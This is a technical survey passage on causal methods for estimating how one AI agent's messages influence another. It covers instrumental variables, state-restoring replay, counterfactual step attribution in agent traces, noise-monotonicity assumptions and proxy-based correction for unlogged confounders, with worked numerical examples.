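Experimenters often control whether a message arrives but not whether the target reads it. A program can hold back half of the source's messages at random, or delay them until the target has acted. The target may still leave a delivered message unread, possibly because of unlogged state that also affects what it does next.

Suppose a message asks the target to run a set of tests. The target is idle half the time and busy the other half, and the log does not record which. It reads a delivered message with probability 0.9 if idle and 0.3 if busy, and it cannot read one that the program held back. Without reading the message, it runs the tests with probability 0.5 if idle and 0.1 if busy. Reading the message adds 0.2 to that probability in either case.

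| Comparison | Calculation | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered messages, read against unread | 0.60 − 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Delivered against held back | 0.42 − 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Instrumental-variable ratio | 0.12 / 0.60 | 0.20 |

The first comparison is confounded, because an idle target is more likely both to read the message and to run the tests anyway. The second is a valid estimate of the effect of delivery, but it understates the effect of reading because the target read only 60% of delivered messages. Dividing by that 60% gives the right answer. In general, with R = 1 for delivered messages and R = 0 for the rest, the ratio is

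[ P(B = 1 | R = 1) − P(B = 1 | R = 0) ] / [ P(read | R = 1) − P(read | R = 0) ]

Random delivery is an instrument here, meaning a variable that changes the supposed cause without sharing any hidden causes with the outcome. The method rests on three main assumptions:

- Delivery is independent of the target's hidden state. A coin toss ensures this, but a network delay may not, because a heavy load on the system can slow messages and keep the target busy.
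- Delivery changes how often the target reads the message.
- Delivery affects the target's behaviour only through reading. This fails if, for example, a notification interrupts the target even when it never opens the message.

Violations of the last assumption matter most when the target reads few messages. If the notification alone made the target more likely to run the tests by 0.03, the ratio would rise from 0.20 to 0.25. If the target also read only 10% of delivered messages, the ratio would be 0.50. A low reading rate makes the estimate noisier too. If the rate fell from 60% to 10%, the same precision would require roughly 36 times as many messages.

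The ratio also gives more weight to situations where the target is more likely to read. Suppose reading adds 0.4 when the target is idle and nothing when it is busy. The average effect over all situations is still 0.2, but the ratio is 0.3, which is the average effect among delivered messages that the target reads. Without a record of which messages the target read, the analyst can estimate only the effect of delivery.

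### Instruments with memory

The simple ratio can fail when the analyst applies it to a continuous run. Thams, Søndergaard and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Causal Effects using Instrumental Time Series*, study a linear model with four series: an instrument I, a cause X, an outcome Y and a hidden confounder. Here, I could be how quickly messages arrive, X how much the target reads, and Y how active the target is. The instrument affects the cause one step later, and the cause affects the outcome one step after that, with strength β. If a is the persistence of the instrument from one step to the next and c is that of the outcome, the simple estimate approaches

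cov(Yₜ, Iₜ₋₂) / cov(Xₜ₋₁, Iₜ₋₂) = β / (1 − ac)

If the true effect β is 0.2 and the persistences a and c are both 0.5, the estimate is 0.27. If a is 0.9 and c is 0.8, the estimate is 0.71, more than three times the true effect, and a longer log would not reduce the bias.

The error comes from earlier messages. When deliveries are fast at one step, they were probably fast at the step before. Those earlier messages made the target more active, and some of that activity persists. A second path therefore connects the instrument to the outcome, Iₜ₋₂ ← Iₜ₋₃ → Xₜ₋₂ → Yₜ₋₁ → Yₜ, and the ratio includes the effect of this path as well as the effect of the latest message.

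Controlling for what the target read and did at the previous step does not solve the problem, because the amount it read, Xₜ₋₂, is a collider between the instrument and the hidden confounder, and holding it fixed opens a new path between them. Thams and colleagues show that controlling for the instrument's own previous value, Iₜ₋₃, is enough in this model. They also propose treating the target's previous activity as a second cause and estimating both effects together, which requires more than one past value of the instrument.

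Randomising each message independently avoids this bias, because a is then zero. The correction matters for natural instruments, such as network delays and outages, and for experiments that keep the same setting for several steps.

### Forced actions and natural actions

A perfect experiment measures the effects of actions picked by something other than the source's own judgement. The same actions may have different effects when the source chooses them, because its choices can depend on private signals that are also relevant to the outcome. *Learning in Causal Markov Games* (Maiti and Bareinboim, 2026) gives an example in which no experiment on forced actions can reveal this difference.

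The example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two people commit crimes together, and after each crime the police question them separately. Each person stays silent or betrays the other. Hidden circumstances, such as the strength of the evidence, affect the payoffs, and each person has an intuition about those circumstances. Both people's intuitions are always right in one environment and always wrong in the other. The table gives each person's payoff per episode.

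| How both people act | Intuitions always right | Intuitions always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Follow their intuitions | 0 | about −2.4 |
| Always betray | −1.9 | −1.9 |
| Copy the other's last action (tit-for-tat) | −1.0 | −1.0 |

The last two rows are the same in both environments because these strategies ignore intuition. Any other strategy that ignores it, such as tossing a coin, would also give the same result in both. In the second environment, people who acted against their intuitions would get 0.

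Maiti and Bareinboim prove that the gap between natural and forced play can be arbitrarily large. Their proof adds a payoff that averages zero when an outsider sets the action but not when the agent's choice follows its hidden signal, and scales that payoff up. A difference in the probability of a target's action can reach 1 but not exceed it. Suppose the target accepts a recommendation only if it agrees with test results that the target can see but the log omits. Half of all changes pass the tests. One source always reads the results correctly, and another always misreads them. The target accepts half of the recommendations from either source if a coin picks them, but all of the first source's and none of the second's if the sources choose for themselves.

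An ordinary log would show this difference, but the experiment does not. The experimenter can get the information from both by recording the source's own choice before tossing the coin. On the steps where the coin matches the recorded choice, the target accepts every recommendation from the first source and none from the second. With language-model agents, recording the choice requires generating the source's message before replacing it.

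One of Maiti and Bareinboim's learning methods relies on a similar record, since every agent's intended action is available after each step. Another is for two agents that never see each other's intended actions. Both first act uniformly at random, and each then infers the other's intentions from the pattern of rewards. After 100,000 random rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent trained this way kept its losses near zero over 10,000 rounds, while a tit-for-tat opponent lost about 35,000 and an opponent that always betrayed lost about 23,000.

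The second method works only if each possible intention affects the rewards in a distinguishable way. The proof also assumes a procedure that requires knowing how often the other agent intends each action, and it does not fully show how to learn this without observing any intentions. If the experimenter runs the source, it is simpler to store the source's choice before overriding it.

An operator who is considering replacing the source with a fixed rule needs to estimate the effect of forced actions. If she instead wants to know what the source's own judgement contributed, she needs to compare forced actions separately for each choice the source intended to make.

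## Replaying a recorded run with one action changed

An operator investigating an incident usually has one recorded run and wants to know whether a particular message in it mattered. If she can restore the whole system to its state just before the message, she can run it forward once with the original message and once with a different one. Both runs start from the same hidden state, so a common cause cannot make them differ, even if nobody knows what that state contains.

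This protection covers only the state that the replay restores. A replay also shows what tends to happen from a given point, which can differ from what would have happened in the recorded run.

### How a replay works

1. Restore every agent and the environment to their state x just before the source acted.
2. Replace the source's action a with another action a′, and change nothing else.
3. Let the target and the rest of the system continue under their usual policies, and record whether the target does b.
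4. Repeat many times with a′, and as many times with the original action a.
5. Compare the two shares of replays in which the target did b.

The result estimates P(b | do(a), x) − P(b | do(a′), x), the influence in that one state. In the hidden-bit example, restoring the full state also restores Z. If Z was 1, the target plays 1 in about 90% of replays whichever action the analyst gives the source, so the estimate is zero even though the log never contained Z. Replay also detects the influence in the XOR example, because the private bit is the same in every replay. The basic social-influence reward makes the same comparison for a single step of the target's policy.

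The point where the replay starts determines which effect the analyst measures. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) distinguishes editing what an agent sees from changing what happened. Suppose the source deletes a configuration file and tells the target. If the analyst removes only the message, the file is still missing, and she measures the direct effect of being told. The target may also face a missing file with no explanation, which never happens in normal operation. To measure the effect of everything the source did, she has to restart from before the deletion.

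### State that a replay fails to restore

A replay can easily omit an agent's memory. Suppose the target once wrote itself a note to ignore the source's recommendations. It now merges a change with probability 0.1 whatever the source recommends, but without the note it would merge with probability 0.9 after an approval and 0.1 after a rejection. A replay that rebuilds the target from its messages but not its notes will give an estimated influence of 0.8, when the true influence is zero.

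If the analyst restores the source and the target but leaves another agent running, such as a coordinator, that agent may still have the rest of the original run in its context and pass on information from after the restore point.

External services change between the recording and the replay, so a web page may have new content or a price may be different. An analyst who compares an edited replay with last week's recording will attribute the resulting differences to her edit. She can avoid this by playing back the recorded responses, but only while the agents keep making the same requests. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp re-ran episodes from a benchmark of tool-using conversations, 52 of 56 model calls departed from the recorded path, so only four could be compared.

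A restoration can also fail without raising an error. In AppWorld, a simulated set of phone apps, the same researchers copied saved database files back into place, but this had no effect because the program was still using databases it held in memory.

Finally, a language model may answer the same request differently each time. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) notes that hosted models vary even at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most likely token. This can happen because computer arithmetic gives slightly different results when the order of operations changes, and that order can depend on how many other requests the provider is processing. In the test by Pakhomov and Nijkamp, a hosted model given a fixed seed reproduced none of the four comparable calls, while a model on a server they controlled reproduced all 34. Four calls is a small sample, and the provider may have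 ignored the seed.

This kind of variation does not bias a comparison of averages if it affects edited and unedited replays equally, but the analyst will need more replays. It is a worse problem if the provider updates the model after the recording, because the replays then measure the influence on a different target.

### Why unedited replays are necessary

Suppose that in a recorded run, the target merged a faulty change after the source approved it. In that state, the target merges with probability 0.3 whatever the source says. The analyst changes the approval to a rejection and replays the run once. The target has a 70% chance of not merging this time, in which case the approval will look like the cause of the merge.

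Trying several edits makes a false conclusion more likely. If she replays the run once with each of three replacement messages and blames the approval when the target fails to merge in any of them, she will wrongly blame it with probability 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%. She can catch the mistake by replaying the run unedited, because the target also fails to merge in 70% of those replays. To estimate the difference in merge rates between edited and unedited replays with a standard error of 0.05, she needs 168 of each.

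Investigators choose runs because something went wrong, so they should expect many replays to go better than the original. A failure that had a 5% chance of happening will be absent from about 95% of replays even if the edit has no effect.

An analyst can also test the restoration by comparing unedited replays with the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tried this in a simulated environment with a fixed script in place of a language model. Tool calls failed at random, either 5% or 20% of the time. At 24 points, they saved a snapshot and restored it five times, starting each process from the same random seed as the original. They used a hash, a short fingerprint of the data, to confirm that the restored snapshots were identical.

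| Comparison, out of 24 states | 5% failure rate | 20% failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Five restored copies disagreed with each other | 0 | 0 |
| Restored copy differed from the original run | 9 | 20 |
| Restored copy differed after restoring the random-number position too | 0 | 0 |

The snapshot did not record the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. All five copies restarted the sequence from the beginning, so they agreed with each other even though they were all wrong. Checking only the final result would also have missed this error, because the script retried failed calls until they worked and always got the same grade. The experiment does not show how much such differences would change a language model's behaviour.

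Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who attributes an agent's behaviour to its history should run the counterfactual and report a "replay certificate", the measured rate at which unedited replays agree with the original run. If the claim is about one run, the replay should reproduce that run exactly when given the same random numbers. If the claim is about averages, the outcomes of restored and original runs should have the same distribution within a margin set in advance.

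The analyst needs many recorded states to check whether unedited replays produce the same distribution of outcomes as the recordings, and she must choose those states without looking at how they turned out. If the target merged after 10% of approvals in those recordings but after 90% in the unedited replays, as in the example with the missing note, the restoration has failed.

No one reported such a certificate for any of the earlier replay methods that Pakhomov and Nijkamp reviewed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp do not apply the full standard in their own paper either. They give a detailed design for an experiment on agents' histories but have not run it.

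### Causal Agent Replay

Shah's Causal Agent Replay is open-source software for finding the step that caused a failure. It can force an action, replace a tool's result, edit the history or swap the model. Its main method keeps all earlier steps as recorded, redraws one step from the agent's own policy, and runs forward from there many times. To measure influence between agents, an analyst could redraw the source's message and define the outcome as whether the target did b.

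Redrawing one step is a problem because it also redraws every step after it. Suppose a run has three steps, and only the second affects the outcome. That step goes wrong with probability 0.4, and the recorded run went wrong.

| Step redrawn | Replays that go wrong | Change from the recorded run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | −60 points |
| 2 | 40% | −60 points |
| 3 | 100% | 0 |

Step 1 appears to matter as much as step 2, but only because redrawing step 1 means that step 2 is redrawn too. Shah's "point-of-commitment" rule therefore assigns blame to the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero, which here is step 2.

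The rule's answer can depend on the number of replays. Suppose that after a bad decision at step 2, redrawing step 3 would make the run succeed 5% of the time. With 20 replays, the interval for step 3 will usually include zero, so the rule attributes the failure to step 2. With 200, the interval will almost always exclude zero, so the rule attributes the failure to step 3 for an effect of 5 points. Subtracting neighbouring rows of the table is more informative, because redrawing from step 3 onwards keeps step 2 as recorded and so acts as an unedited replay for step 2. The differences give an effect of 60 points for step 2 and none for step 1.

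Failures that need two mistakes require a different calculation. The software uses Shapley values, which average a step's contribution over every combination of other steps that the analyst could hold fixed. One of Shah's tests has two relevant steps, and the outcome is bad only if both go wrong. The stated total effect of 0.91 implies that each goes wrong with probability 0.3. Holding both steps at their bad values gives a bad outcome every time, holding one gives 0.3, and holding neither gives 0.09. Each step's Shapley value is therefore

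½ [(0.3 − 0.09) + (1 − 0.3)] = 0.455

The software estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for these steps and about zero for an irrelevant third step. Redrawing one step at a time instead gives effects of 0.91 and 0.70, which add up to much more than the total.

Shah validated the method only on two synthetic models like these. The results show that the calculations work when the causal structure is known and restoration is perfect, but they are little evidence of how the method performs on agents with real memories and tools. The demonstrations used mocked tools with reproducible results, and Shah leaves tools with real side effects out of scope. The software is designed to report how often replayed actions match the recorded ones, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that the paper gives no match rate.

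Redrawing the message can miss the influence of a predictable source, as the social-influence reward can, so the analyst may have to force a message that the source would rarely send.

### CausalFlow: replacing steps and predicting the rest

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar et al., 2026) looks for a step that, if replaced, turns a failed run into a success. For each step, a language model proposes three small corrections. The system substitutes each correction and determines what would follow. The step's "causal responsibility score" is 1 if any of the three leads to success and 0 otherwise.

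CausalFlow runs the steps after the changed action only when it has a program that can execute them. Otherwise, a language model predicts the outcome of the edited run. CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%) across four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Failures | Repaired | How the system determined the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 330 | 173 | Main text lists it as predicted, appendix as executed |
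| MBPP (Python programming) | 488 | 201 | Executed |
| SealQA Hard (questions that need web search) | 146 | 32 | Predicted |
| MedBrowseComp (medical web search) | 335 | 149 | Predicted |

At least 181 of the repairs, and possibly 354, therefore depend on a prediction. The MBPP figures also contain an error, because 523 successes and 488 failures add up to 1,011, not the stated total of 947 problems. Bonagiri and colleagues checked 30 repairs by hand on each of the two search benchmarks and found that about 91% and 86% were correct. This check supports the repaired answers but does not test whether the original agent would have reached them after the edit. A model that predicts the rest of the run from the trace has no access to unlogged memory or a service's hidden state.

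The score is better evidence that a step can be repaired than that it caused the failure. Suppose an agent misreads a number at step 2 and adds correctly at step 5. Replacing the total at step 5 with the right answer fixes the run, although the mistake was at step 2. The system makes such repairs more likely because the prompt that generates them includes the correct answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. Removing the answer from the prompt lowered the repair rate on SealQA Hard by 21 percentage points, from 21.9%.

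The scoring procedure also includes no unedited replays. If the later steps involve chance and an unedited replay succeeds 20% of the time, at least one of three irrelevant edits will appear to work in 49% of cases. This problem does not arise in deterministic programs, but most interactions between agents are not deterministic.

### Debugging from the trace alone

Replay takes a lot of compute. Testing three edits to each of 200 events, with 20 replays per edit, requires 12,000 replays. Replay may also be impossible, for example when the provider has withdrawn the model. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (Cha, Weon and Kang, 2026) therefore trains a program to predict which events would have large effects in a replay.

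The program uses 13 features of each event, such as its position in the network of messages, how new its content is and whether it stays in memory. It is trained on replays that delete one event at a time, and after training it needs only the trace. On types of traces absent from its training data, its top five events included 93% of the five with the largest replay effects. An earlier version that gave each feature a fixed weight found 73%. A method that tested candidates by replay found 91%, using about 12 replays per trace, and Cha and colleagues say that replay is more accurate when many replays can be run.

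These figures measure agreement with a deterministic replay that only deletes events. Most of the traces came from converted question-answering, summarisation and programming datasets, so the program might do worse on agents that make random choices or use real services.

Cha and colleagues also tried a simpler version on Who&When, a set of 184 failed multi-agent runs in which people had labelled the decisive step. This version picked the exact step in 37% of automatically generated runs and 24% of hand-crafted ones. Claude Sonnet 4, an older language model, scored 39% and 19% by reading the runs. The labels are human judgements, so agreement with them does not show that changing the step would have changed the outcome.

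A reader cannot tell the hidden-bit example from the version where the target copies the source by looking at a trace alone. Patterns across many traces can also reflect how the collection was assembled. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined 9,199 runs in which an attack led an agent to act unsafely, and found that 84.9% of the attacks arrived through responses from online services. But 84.6% of the test cases they classified delivered attacks that way, so the 84.9% figure is not evidence that agents are more vulnerable to service responses than to local files.

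Trace-only methods are most useful for choosing which steps to replay. An analyst who can replay only five of 200 steps is likely to find more by using such a method to choose them than by choosing at random.

### What would have happened in this run

Suppose that in a certain state the target can merge a change, ask a question or reject the change. The probabilities of these actions are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 if the source approves, and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 if it objects. Approving instead of objecting therefore raises the probability of a merge by 0.3. In the recorded run, the source approved and the target merged. Would the target have merged if the source had objected?

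Replays with fresh random draws give 20%, but they don't account for what we can infer from the recorded merge about the target's original random draw. If the target picks its action with a single random number, the merge means that number was in a certain range, and the same number might also lead to a merge after an objection. The analyst has to keep that number and change only the source's action.

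Software can sometimes replay a recorded run exactly by storing the random numbers along with the rest of the state. When one action is changed, each number must still be used for the same decision. If all agents draw from one sequence and the edited message is one token longer, every later draw shifts by one place. The target may then act differently even if it never reads the message. Giving each agent and step its own sequence prevents this shift, but not all mismatches. Shah notes that shared random numbers are hard to use once language models' contexts have diverged, and leaves this problem for later work.

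Without the stored random numbers, the analyst has to assume how chance enters each decision. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) note in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* that several causal models can fit the same observed behaviour and give different counterfactuals. Experiments do not settle which model is right, because each run shows the target's response to only one message with a given random draw.

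### Noise monotonicity

One way to choose among these models is to assume noise monotonicity. The analyst orders each variable's possible values and assumes that, for any fixed inputs, a larger random number never produces a value earlier in that order.

Suppose a random number u, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, determines the target's action, with the actions ordered merge, ask, reject. After an approval, the target merges if u is at most 0.5. After an objection, it merges if u is at most 0.2, asks if u is between 0.2 and 0.5, and rejects otherwise. The recorded merge means that u was at most 0.5, so after an objection the target would have merged with probability 0.4, asked with probability 0.6, and never rejected.

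*Agent-Specific Effects* gives a general formula. For two possible inputs i and j, the probability that a variable X would be x under i and y under j, with the same noise, is

max{ 0, min[ P(X ≤ x | i), P(X ≤ y | j) ] − max[ P(X < x | i), P(X < y | j) ] }

The signs ≤ and < refer to the chosen order. For a merge after approval and a question after objection, this gives min(0.5, 0.5) − max(0, 0.2) = 0.3. Dividing by 0.5, the probability of the recorded merge, gives 0.6, as before.

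The answer depends on the noise model, as the table shows.

| Noise model | Merge after an objection | Ask | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number, order merge–ask–reject | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| One number, order reject–ask–merge | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| One number, order merge–reject–ask | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| Random score added to each option, highest total wins | 40% | 14% | 46% |
| Separate draw for each possible message | 20% | 30% | 50% |

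The fourth row uses Gumbel-max sampling, which adds an independent random number to the logarithm of each option's probability. All five models produce the same logs and experimental results. In a sixth model, the target would merge after an objection only when it would not have merged after an approval, which would make the answer 0%.

*Agent-Specific Effects* proves that, for any order of the values, a model with noise monotonicity can reproduce any observed distribution of states and actions. An analyst therefore cannot check for this property with more runs. The choice of order is easier to justify for values that have a natural one, such as doses of a drug, than for a choice between tools.

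### Effects that pass through particular agents

The same problem arises when an analyst wants to know how much of an action's effect passed through another agent. *Agent-Specific Effects* defines this quantity by comparing three versions of a run:

- In the changed version, the source takes the new action and everyone responds.
- In the reference version, the source takes the original action.
- In the mixed version, the source takes the original action, but the chosen agents act as they did in the changed version. All other agents act as they did in the reference version.

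The difference in outcome between the mixed and reference versions is the effect that passes through the chosen agents.

The calculation requires the environment's next state to take two values at once. The chosen agents respond to the state that the new action produces, but those responses must then be applied in the state that the original action produces. *Agent-Specific Effects* proves that this quantity is not identifiable, even from experimental data, when the outcome comes more than one step after the action.

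The paper's identification theorem gives a unique answer for a recorded run if every state and action satisfies noise monotonicity in a known order and all the random terms are independent of each other. The analyst can then infer the possible values of the random terms from the recorded run, reuse them in all three versions and average the results.

In a test where six agents moved through a network and the researchers knew the true model, using the wrong order often caused large errors. Reversing the whole order caused relatively small ones, which fits the first two rows of the table. Another test simulated sepsis treatment, with an AI system that recommended treatments and a clinician who could override them. When the clinician always accepted the recommendations, the measured effect through the clinician fell to zero, as it should, but a standard alternative based on causal paths still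 gave a nonzero effect.

Triantafyllou and colleagues apply the method to a single failed treatment in the same simulator, in which the clinician accepted the AI's recommendation at step 10. They estimate that the treatment would have succeeded with probability 0.82 if the clinician had chosen a different action at that step. Of this 0.82, about 0.37 passed through later decisions by the clinician and the AI, with the larger share through the AI's, and about 0.45 passed through changes in the patient's condition. The simulator provided only probabilities, so these figures depend on the assumed noise model.

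Unlogged state violates the theorem's other assumption, that the random terms are independent. In the hidden-bit example, suppose both agents played 1 in the recorded run. An analyst who fits a noise-monotonic model to the logged actions would calculate that, if the source had played 0, the target would still have played 1 with probability 0.18/0.82, or 22%. She would conclude with 78% probability that the target played 1 because the source did. A replay that restored Z and the target's random draw but changed the source's action to 0 would show the target playing 1 every time.

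## Estimates and bounds when a common cause stays unrecorded

Full records, randomisation and replay can each remove the bias from a common cause, but an analyst may have none of them. Often she has only an old log of agents that no longer run, and the log omits something both agents responded to. She then has to assume something about the missing cause. Strong assumptions give a single estimate of the influence, while weaker ones give only a range.

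### Similar agents and linked agents

Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, examined this problem in networks of people. Friends tend to behave alike. They may influence each other, or similar people may become friends in the first place, a tendency known as homophily. If unrecorded traits affect both people's behaviour and their choice of friends, no amount of data on friendships and behaviour can separate the two explanations. The backdoor path is

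source's action ← source's trait → link ← target's trait → target's action

The link between two agents is a collider, so an analyst who studies only linked pairs selects on it and opens a non-causal path between the agents' behaviour. Neither longer histories nor assuming that every relationship is linear closes this path. The analyst can identify the influence by recording either the traits that affect behaviour or the traits that affect which agents are linked.

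An operator or a coordinating program usually chooses which AI agents are linked. Suppose half of all agents run on one base model and half on another. Agents on the first model flag a certain kind of file with probability 0.9 and agents on the second with probability 0.1, whatever other agents do. The coordinating program pairs agents on the same model 80% of the time. In the pooled log, the target flags the file in 69% of pairs where the source did and in 31% of the others, a difference of 0.38 that isn't due to the source's influence. Adjusting for either agent's model removes this difference. The same bias arises when agents are paired by prompt template, which logs are more likely to omit.

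If every agent has the same model and prompt, these are constants and cannot by themselves create a dependence between the agents. But they make the agents react alike to whatever does vary, so an unlogged shared document or price will produce a larger bias.

Ogburn (2017), in *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data*, treats this kind of shared environment as a separate source of confounding. In her example, two students gain weight at different times after fast food restaurants open in their neighbourhood, and the one who gains weight first again looks like the cause. She also explains why controlling for earlier outcomes is not enough. Two injured runners may become friends while both are still thin, when their weights do not yet reflect the injuries that will later make them gain weight.

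A hidden trait can make one-way friendships look like evidence of influence when there is none. According to a popular argument, if one person names another as a friend but not the reverse, influence should make the named friend the better predictor, while similarity should work equally in both directions. Shalizi and Thomas simulated networks of 400 people with no influence, in which people preferred to name friends near the middle of the range of a hidden trait. If the argument were right, the two regression coefficients would have differed only by chance, but the named friend's was larger in about 77% of 5,000 simulations. The argument fails when the people named differ systematically from those who name them and the trait's relation to behaviour varies along its range. Agents that many others read, such as coordinators, probably differ from their readers too.

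Shalizi and Thomas also suggest a test that doesn't use the links between agents. The analyst splits all the agents into two groups at random, predicts one group's behaviour from the other's past, and averages the results over many splits. If the hidden traits are unrelated before anyone forms links, only influence can make one group's past predict the other's behaviour. The test may have little statistical power, and it would give a false positive if one unrecorded document had reached agents in both groups.

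Similar agents also provide less evidence than their number suggests. Ogburn gives the effective size of a sample of n people as n/(1 + b/σ²), where σ² is the variance of the outcome and b is the sum of the covariances between different people, divided by n. If the outcomes of 100 agents have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, the agents provide about as much information on the average outcome as nine independent agents. An analyst who ignores the correlation will report confidence intervals that are much too narrow.

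### Negative controls

A negative control is either a variable that the supposed cause cannot affect or a supposed cause that cannot affect the outcome. In both cases, an apparent effect indicates confounding. Egami and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2021), in *Identification and Estimation of Causal Peer Effects Using Double Negative Controls*, cite a study that applied popular methods to acne, height and headaches and found that friends seemed to influence all three.

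For agents, a useful control is a third agent with the same model and inputs as the source but no channel to the target. Shalizi and Thomas describe a similar design for people, in which the target presumably was influenced if it depends more on the source than on the control. In the hidden-bit example, a control agent that copies the bit with probability 0.9 has the same logged difference of 0.64 as the source, so the excess is correctly zero.

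Subtracting the control agent's logged difference from the source's does not always give the right size for the influence. In the version where the target avoids the source's action, the source's logged difference is zero and the control's is 0.14. The excess of −0.14 has the right sign, but the true influence is −0.40. The source's logged difference combines a negative influence with confounding, while the control's reflects a bit whose effect on the target is partly cancelled by the source.

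### Correcting the bias with two proxies

Egami and Tchetgen Tchetgen use two negative controls together to estimate influence instead of only detecting bias. Both must carry information about the hidden state, which makes them proxies. In terms of agents, with W and V for the two proxies, the conditions are:

- Given the hidden state, W is independent of the source's action.
- Given the hidden state and the source's action, V is independent of both W and the target's action.
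- There is a function h(w, a), called a bridge, whose average at each value of the hidden state equals the probability that the target plays 1 after source action a.

The analyst does not need to know the bridge in advance. Since V is related to W and the target only through the hidden state and the source's action, averaging over the hidden state gives

P(B = 1 | a, v) = Σ h(w, a) P(w | a, v)

The log contains everything in this equation except h. Once the analyst has solved for h, the influence follows from

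P(B = 1 | do(a)) = Σ h(w, a) P(w)

Suppose two monitoring programs each report the hidden bit correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, and do not interact with either agent. The table gives the logged frequencies on the steps where the source played 1.

| | V reads 1 | V reads 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Target plays 1 | 0.878 | 0.654 |
| W reads 1 | 0.784 | 0.615 |

Between the columns, the target's frequency changes by 0.225 and W's by 0.168, so the target's changes 1.33 times as much as W's. In the whole log, W is 1 half the time. Lowering W's frequency from 0.615 to 0.5 lowers the target's frequency by 0.115 × 1.33 = 0.154, from 0.654 to 0.50. The steps where the source played 0 also give 0.50, so the estimated influence is zero.

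Adding the proxies as ordinary control variables works much less well. Adjusting for one proxy reduces the false difference from 0.64 to 0.53, and adjusting for both reduces it only to 0.40.

The method is sensitive to its assumptions. If the source playing 1 makes W 10 percentage points more likely to read 1, the estimate becomes −0.13 even though the true influence is still zero. The estimate is also less precise when V is less accurate. If V were right only 55% of the time, the target's frequency would differ by about 3 percentage points between the two columns and W's by about 2, so the ratio would be very noisy in a short log.

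For categorical data, W must have at least as many possible values as the hidden state. A monitor that reports yes or no can serve as W when the hidden state is a single bit, but not when it is a missing document that could have said any of a hundred relevant things.

The agents' earlier actions can sometimes serve as proxies. In the persistent-bit example, using the target's earlier action as W and the source's earlier action as V removes the bias completely. But if the source does influence the target, its earlier action may have had a lasting effect on the target, which violates the conditions. The calculation is safer as a test of whether there is any influence than as an estimate of its size. Even as a test, it assumes that the hidden state has only two values and that nothing else persists between steps.

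In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025) use proxies to analyze logged decisions by an expert who saw a context that the log omits. They correct the expected reward for confounding if certain matrices of proxy probabilities are invertible. But they leave their model of the next state as an average over the contexts in which the expert took each action. An analyst who treated the target's next action as part of that next state would therefore still get a confounded estimate.

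### Traits inferred from the whole network

A network's pattern of links can be a proxy for unrecorded traits. If agents with similar traits tend to be linked, the links fall into clusters, and an agent's cluster gives some information about its traits. Shalizi and Thomas expected that controlling for clusters would usually reduce the confounding without eliminating it.

Shalizi and McFowland (2016), in *Estimating Causal Peer Influence in Homophilous Social Networks by Inferring Latent Locations*, found conditions under which controlling for each member's estimated location in the network eliminates the confounding in large networks. They assume that each member has a hidden location, either one of a fixed number of groups or a point in a continuous space, and that the locations alone determine the probability of each link. The analyst estimates every location from the links and adds it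 to a linear regression of each member's behaviour on its neighbours' past behaviour.

When the members of a network belong to groups, the probability of assigning any member to the wrong group is at most n × e^(−cn) for a large enough network of n members, where c is a positive constant that depends on how distinct the groups are. Since this bound falls exponentially, the estimate of influence approaches the true value as the network grows.

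Most teams of AI agents are too small for this to help, and two agents with one link have no clusters at all. The approach also requires the links to reflect the relevant traits. If a program assigns partners at random, there are no clusters, but there is no homophily either. In the example with two base models, if the analyst infers the target's model correctly 90% of the time and the errors are random, the false difference falls from 0.38 to 0.16.

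A trait that affects behaviour but not links is harder to handle. Shalizi and McFowland allow such traits, but they assume that once the analyst knows the estimated location, a neighbour's behaviour gives no further information about such a trait. That assumption fails when two agents happen to read the same document during the run.

### Linear models with hidden series

An analyst with measurements over time can make assumptions about how the hidden cause behaves. Geiger and colleagues model the recorded series X and the hidden series Z as one linear system:

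Xₜ = J Xₜ₋₁ + K Zₜ₋₁ + noise

Zₜ = L Xₜ₋₁ + N Zₜ₋₁ + noise

The matrix J holds the influences between recorded series, which the analyst wants. K holds the effects of the hidden series on the recorded ones, L the effects in the other direction, and N the hidden series' effects on one another. There may be no more hidden series than recorded ones, which the researchers acknowledge may be a strong assumption. They prove three theorems:

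- The log determines J uniquely if all the noise terms are non-Gaussian and independent of one another, and two matrices have full rank. One is K. The other contains the covariances of the whole system's state with the current and previous records.
- Under the same conditions, the log also determines every column of K with at least two nonzero entries, up to its scale. This shows which recorded series share a hidden driver and how strongly each one responds relative to the others.
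- If the recorded series do not affect the hidden ones, the noise can have any distribution. The same two matrices must have full rank, and a polynomial derived from the system must have distinct roots. With n recorded series, the covariances then narrow J down to at most (2n)!/(n!)² possibilities.

That maximum is six for two recorded agents and 252 for five, so an analyst may still need outside knowledge to choose among them.

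The conditions on rank and roots fail only for special parameter values, but simple systems can have those values. In the Gaussian example, the source reacts to a hidden driver after one step and the target after two. A system with no hidden driver, in which the target responds to the source with a coefficient of 0.5, would produce a log with the same distribution if it had the right noise variances, so no method could distinguish the two systems using only the log.

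Non-Gaussian noise can make it possible to distinguish an unlogged common cause from real influence. Suppose the driver and the source's own noise are each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The regression still gives a coefficient of 0.5, but its errors now depend on the source's last value. When that value is 2 or −2, the error is just the target's own noise. When it is 0, the error is the target's noise plus or minus 1. A real linear influence with independent noise would not produce this pattern. However, a target that behaves more erratically after certain source actions could also produce it, so the test depends on the linear model being right.

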